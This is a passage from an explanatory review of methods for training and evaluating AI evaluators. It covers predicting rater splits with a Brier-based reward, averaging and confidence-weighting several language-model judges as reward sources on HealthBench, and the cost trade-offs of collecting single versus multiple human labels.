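This is the Brier score subtracted from 1, so higher is better. Suppose 60% of people prefer B. An evaluator that always predicts 1 for such pairs gets a reward of 1 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.60. One that predicts 0.6 gets 0.84 when the rater chose B and 0.64 when they chose A, for an average of 0.76. No other prediction has a higher average, so this scoring rewards learning the split even though each pair has only one rater's opinion.

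Li and colleagues compared this method with training directly on splits, giving each the same budget of 50,000 labels. They spread one label each over 50,000 pairs for the reward-based method, and gave ten labels each to 5,000 pairs for the other. These are results for the model Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | Squared error in the predicted split | Agreement with the majority | Same winner when the answers swap places |
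|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities from the untrained model | 0.116 | 80.7% | 79.6% |
| The same, rescaled to reduce overconfidence | 0.084 | 80.7% | 79.6% |
| 5,000 pairs with ten labels | 0.097 | 83.1% | 83.8% |
| 50,000 pairs with one label | 0.076 | 87.1% | 89.3% |

Training on single labels gave the best results, but both the training method and the number of pairs differed, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more. Surprisingly, simple rescaling predicted the splits more accurately than training on ten labels per pair, although it couldn't improve the choice of winner.

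The larger problem is that the labels came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing randomly chosen personas. The evaluator learned to predict how one model would answer in different roles, which may differ from how people would split. On 1,000 comparisons judged by three human experts, the evaluator agreed with the majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. But that test used majority labels, so it didn't measure whether a predicted 60–40 split matches a real one.

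A predicted split also has the limits of forced choice. If people find both answers reasonable but tend to choose the longer one, the evaluator will learn that habit as a preference. Like the reward models that output a range of scores, the split also doesn't show why people disagree.

### Averaging several model judges

Developers who can't afford many human ratings sometimes average the scores of several language models instead. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) tested this practice by training a small model on medical questions. A judge scored the model's answers against a list of criteria for each question, and the scores served as rewards. The researchers then tested the trained model on the English questions in HealthBench, a medical benchmark.

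| Judge or judges used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o mini, the best single judge | 0.339 |
| Average of Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.307 |
| The same average, without disputed answers | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| The same weighting, without disputed answers | 0.364 |

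Averaging Gemini and DeepSeek gave a worse result than using DeepSeek alone. If one judge gives an answer 2 and the other gives it 5, the average of 3.5 matches neither judge's opinion. The researchers therefore discarded the scores when the judges differed by more than about 1.2 points on a five-point scale, which happened for about 5% of answers. They kept each disputed answer neutral by giving it the average reward of the undisputed answers to the same question.

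The confidence weighting uses the probabilities that a judge assigns to each score, like the method that Wang, Zhang and Choi tested. The researchers use these probabilities to calculate the judge's mean score and give the judge a weight of 1 / (1 + variance). A judge that assigns all its probability to 4 has a weight of 1. One that splits its probability equally between 2 and 4 has a mean of 3, a variance of 1 and a weight of 0.5, so the combined score is 3.67 instead of the plain average of 3.5. On its own, this weighting didn't beat either judge, and it helped only after the researchers removed the disputed answers.

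The result for dropping disputed answers is less certain than the table suggests. On a sample of 1,000 HealthBench questions, the Gemini and DeepSeek pair scored 0.314 with nothing dropped, 0.273 with 2% dropped, 0.330 with 5% dropped, and 0.251 with 14% dropped. It is hard to see why removing 2% of the answers would lower the score so much when removing 5% raises it. Chance differences between training runs seem a more likely explanation, and the reported intervals for HealthBench don't include them because they cover only the choice of questions. The researchers also chose the 5% setting using questions from the same benchmark as the final test.

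They repeated the experiment with graduate-level science questions, training each model five times. Their method scored 0.412 and the best single judge scored 0.406, a difference that was not statistically significant. The best setting here dropped about 24% of the answers, so a developer can't simply reuse the medical threshold.

Liu and colleagues also warn that dropping disputed answers may remove cases in which only one judge noticed a danger. In medicine, sending such cases to a doctor would be safer. In creative work, filtering could remove the outputs that some people love and others hate. Two models may also agree because they share a blind spot, so their agreement is no substitute for asking people.

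Subasic and colleagues used human ratings to learn how to combine their evaluators, instead of averaging the evaluators' scores. On UPHELD, their best combination of word overlap, similarity of meaning and model judges correlated at 0.63 with people's ratings of content, compared with 0.58 for the best single measure. But on conversations from another dataset, the combination's correlation fell to 0.23 while the best single measure reached 0.50, apparently because the combination had fit patterns specific to UPHELD.

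### What extra ratings cost, and the case for one label

Adding response sets takes fairly little extra work. In the draft by Guerdan and colleagues, about 100 ratings that paired a forced choice with a response set were enough to estimate how people choose when both answers seem reasonable. Using that estimate to adjust the remaining forced choices worked almost as well as knowing the true relationship. The adjustment assumes that people resolve doubt in the same way throughout a task, which was true in the simulated data. Nobody has properly measured how response sets affect raters' effort, but Guerdan's notes suggest that they may even save effort on yes/no questions, because raters don't have to agonise over a choice, and that long lists of options could take longer.

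Some tasks don't need response sets. If a form adds a "maybe" option and tells raters to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable, a forced choice records the same information as a response set. A clearly defined "tie" option does the same for comparisons.

Measuring the split on every item takes many more ratings. If people divide evenly, the 95% margin of error is about 31 percentage points with ten raters and 20 points with 25. Reducing it to 10 points takes about 96 raters. The 18,750 ratings that Jiang and colleagues collected for 750 responses would have covered 6,250 responses at three ratings each. A sensible compromise is to collect many ratings for a small test set and few for the rest.

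Collecting one label per item is an efficient way to compare evaluators when each item has one right answer. Suppose each human label is right 80% of the time, and the labeling mistakes are unrelated to the evaluators' mistakes. An evaluator that is 90% accurate will agree with 74% of the labels, and one that is 80% accurate will agree with 68%. Both figures understate the evaluators' accuracy, but the better evaluator still comes first. If the two evaluators' mistakes are also unrelated to each other, a developer who takes the majority of three ratings per item will need about 70% more ratings to tell the evaluators apart as well as with single labels, so the money is better spent on labeling more items.

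One label per item is also easy to publish, and other laboratories can use it to compute the same agreement score. There is little reason to ask 25 people about arithmetic, whether code runs, or a fact in a document. The saving disappears if people and an evaluator tend to make the same mistakes, such as trusting a confident tone. The developer would then do better to pay one person to check the facts.
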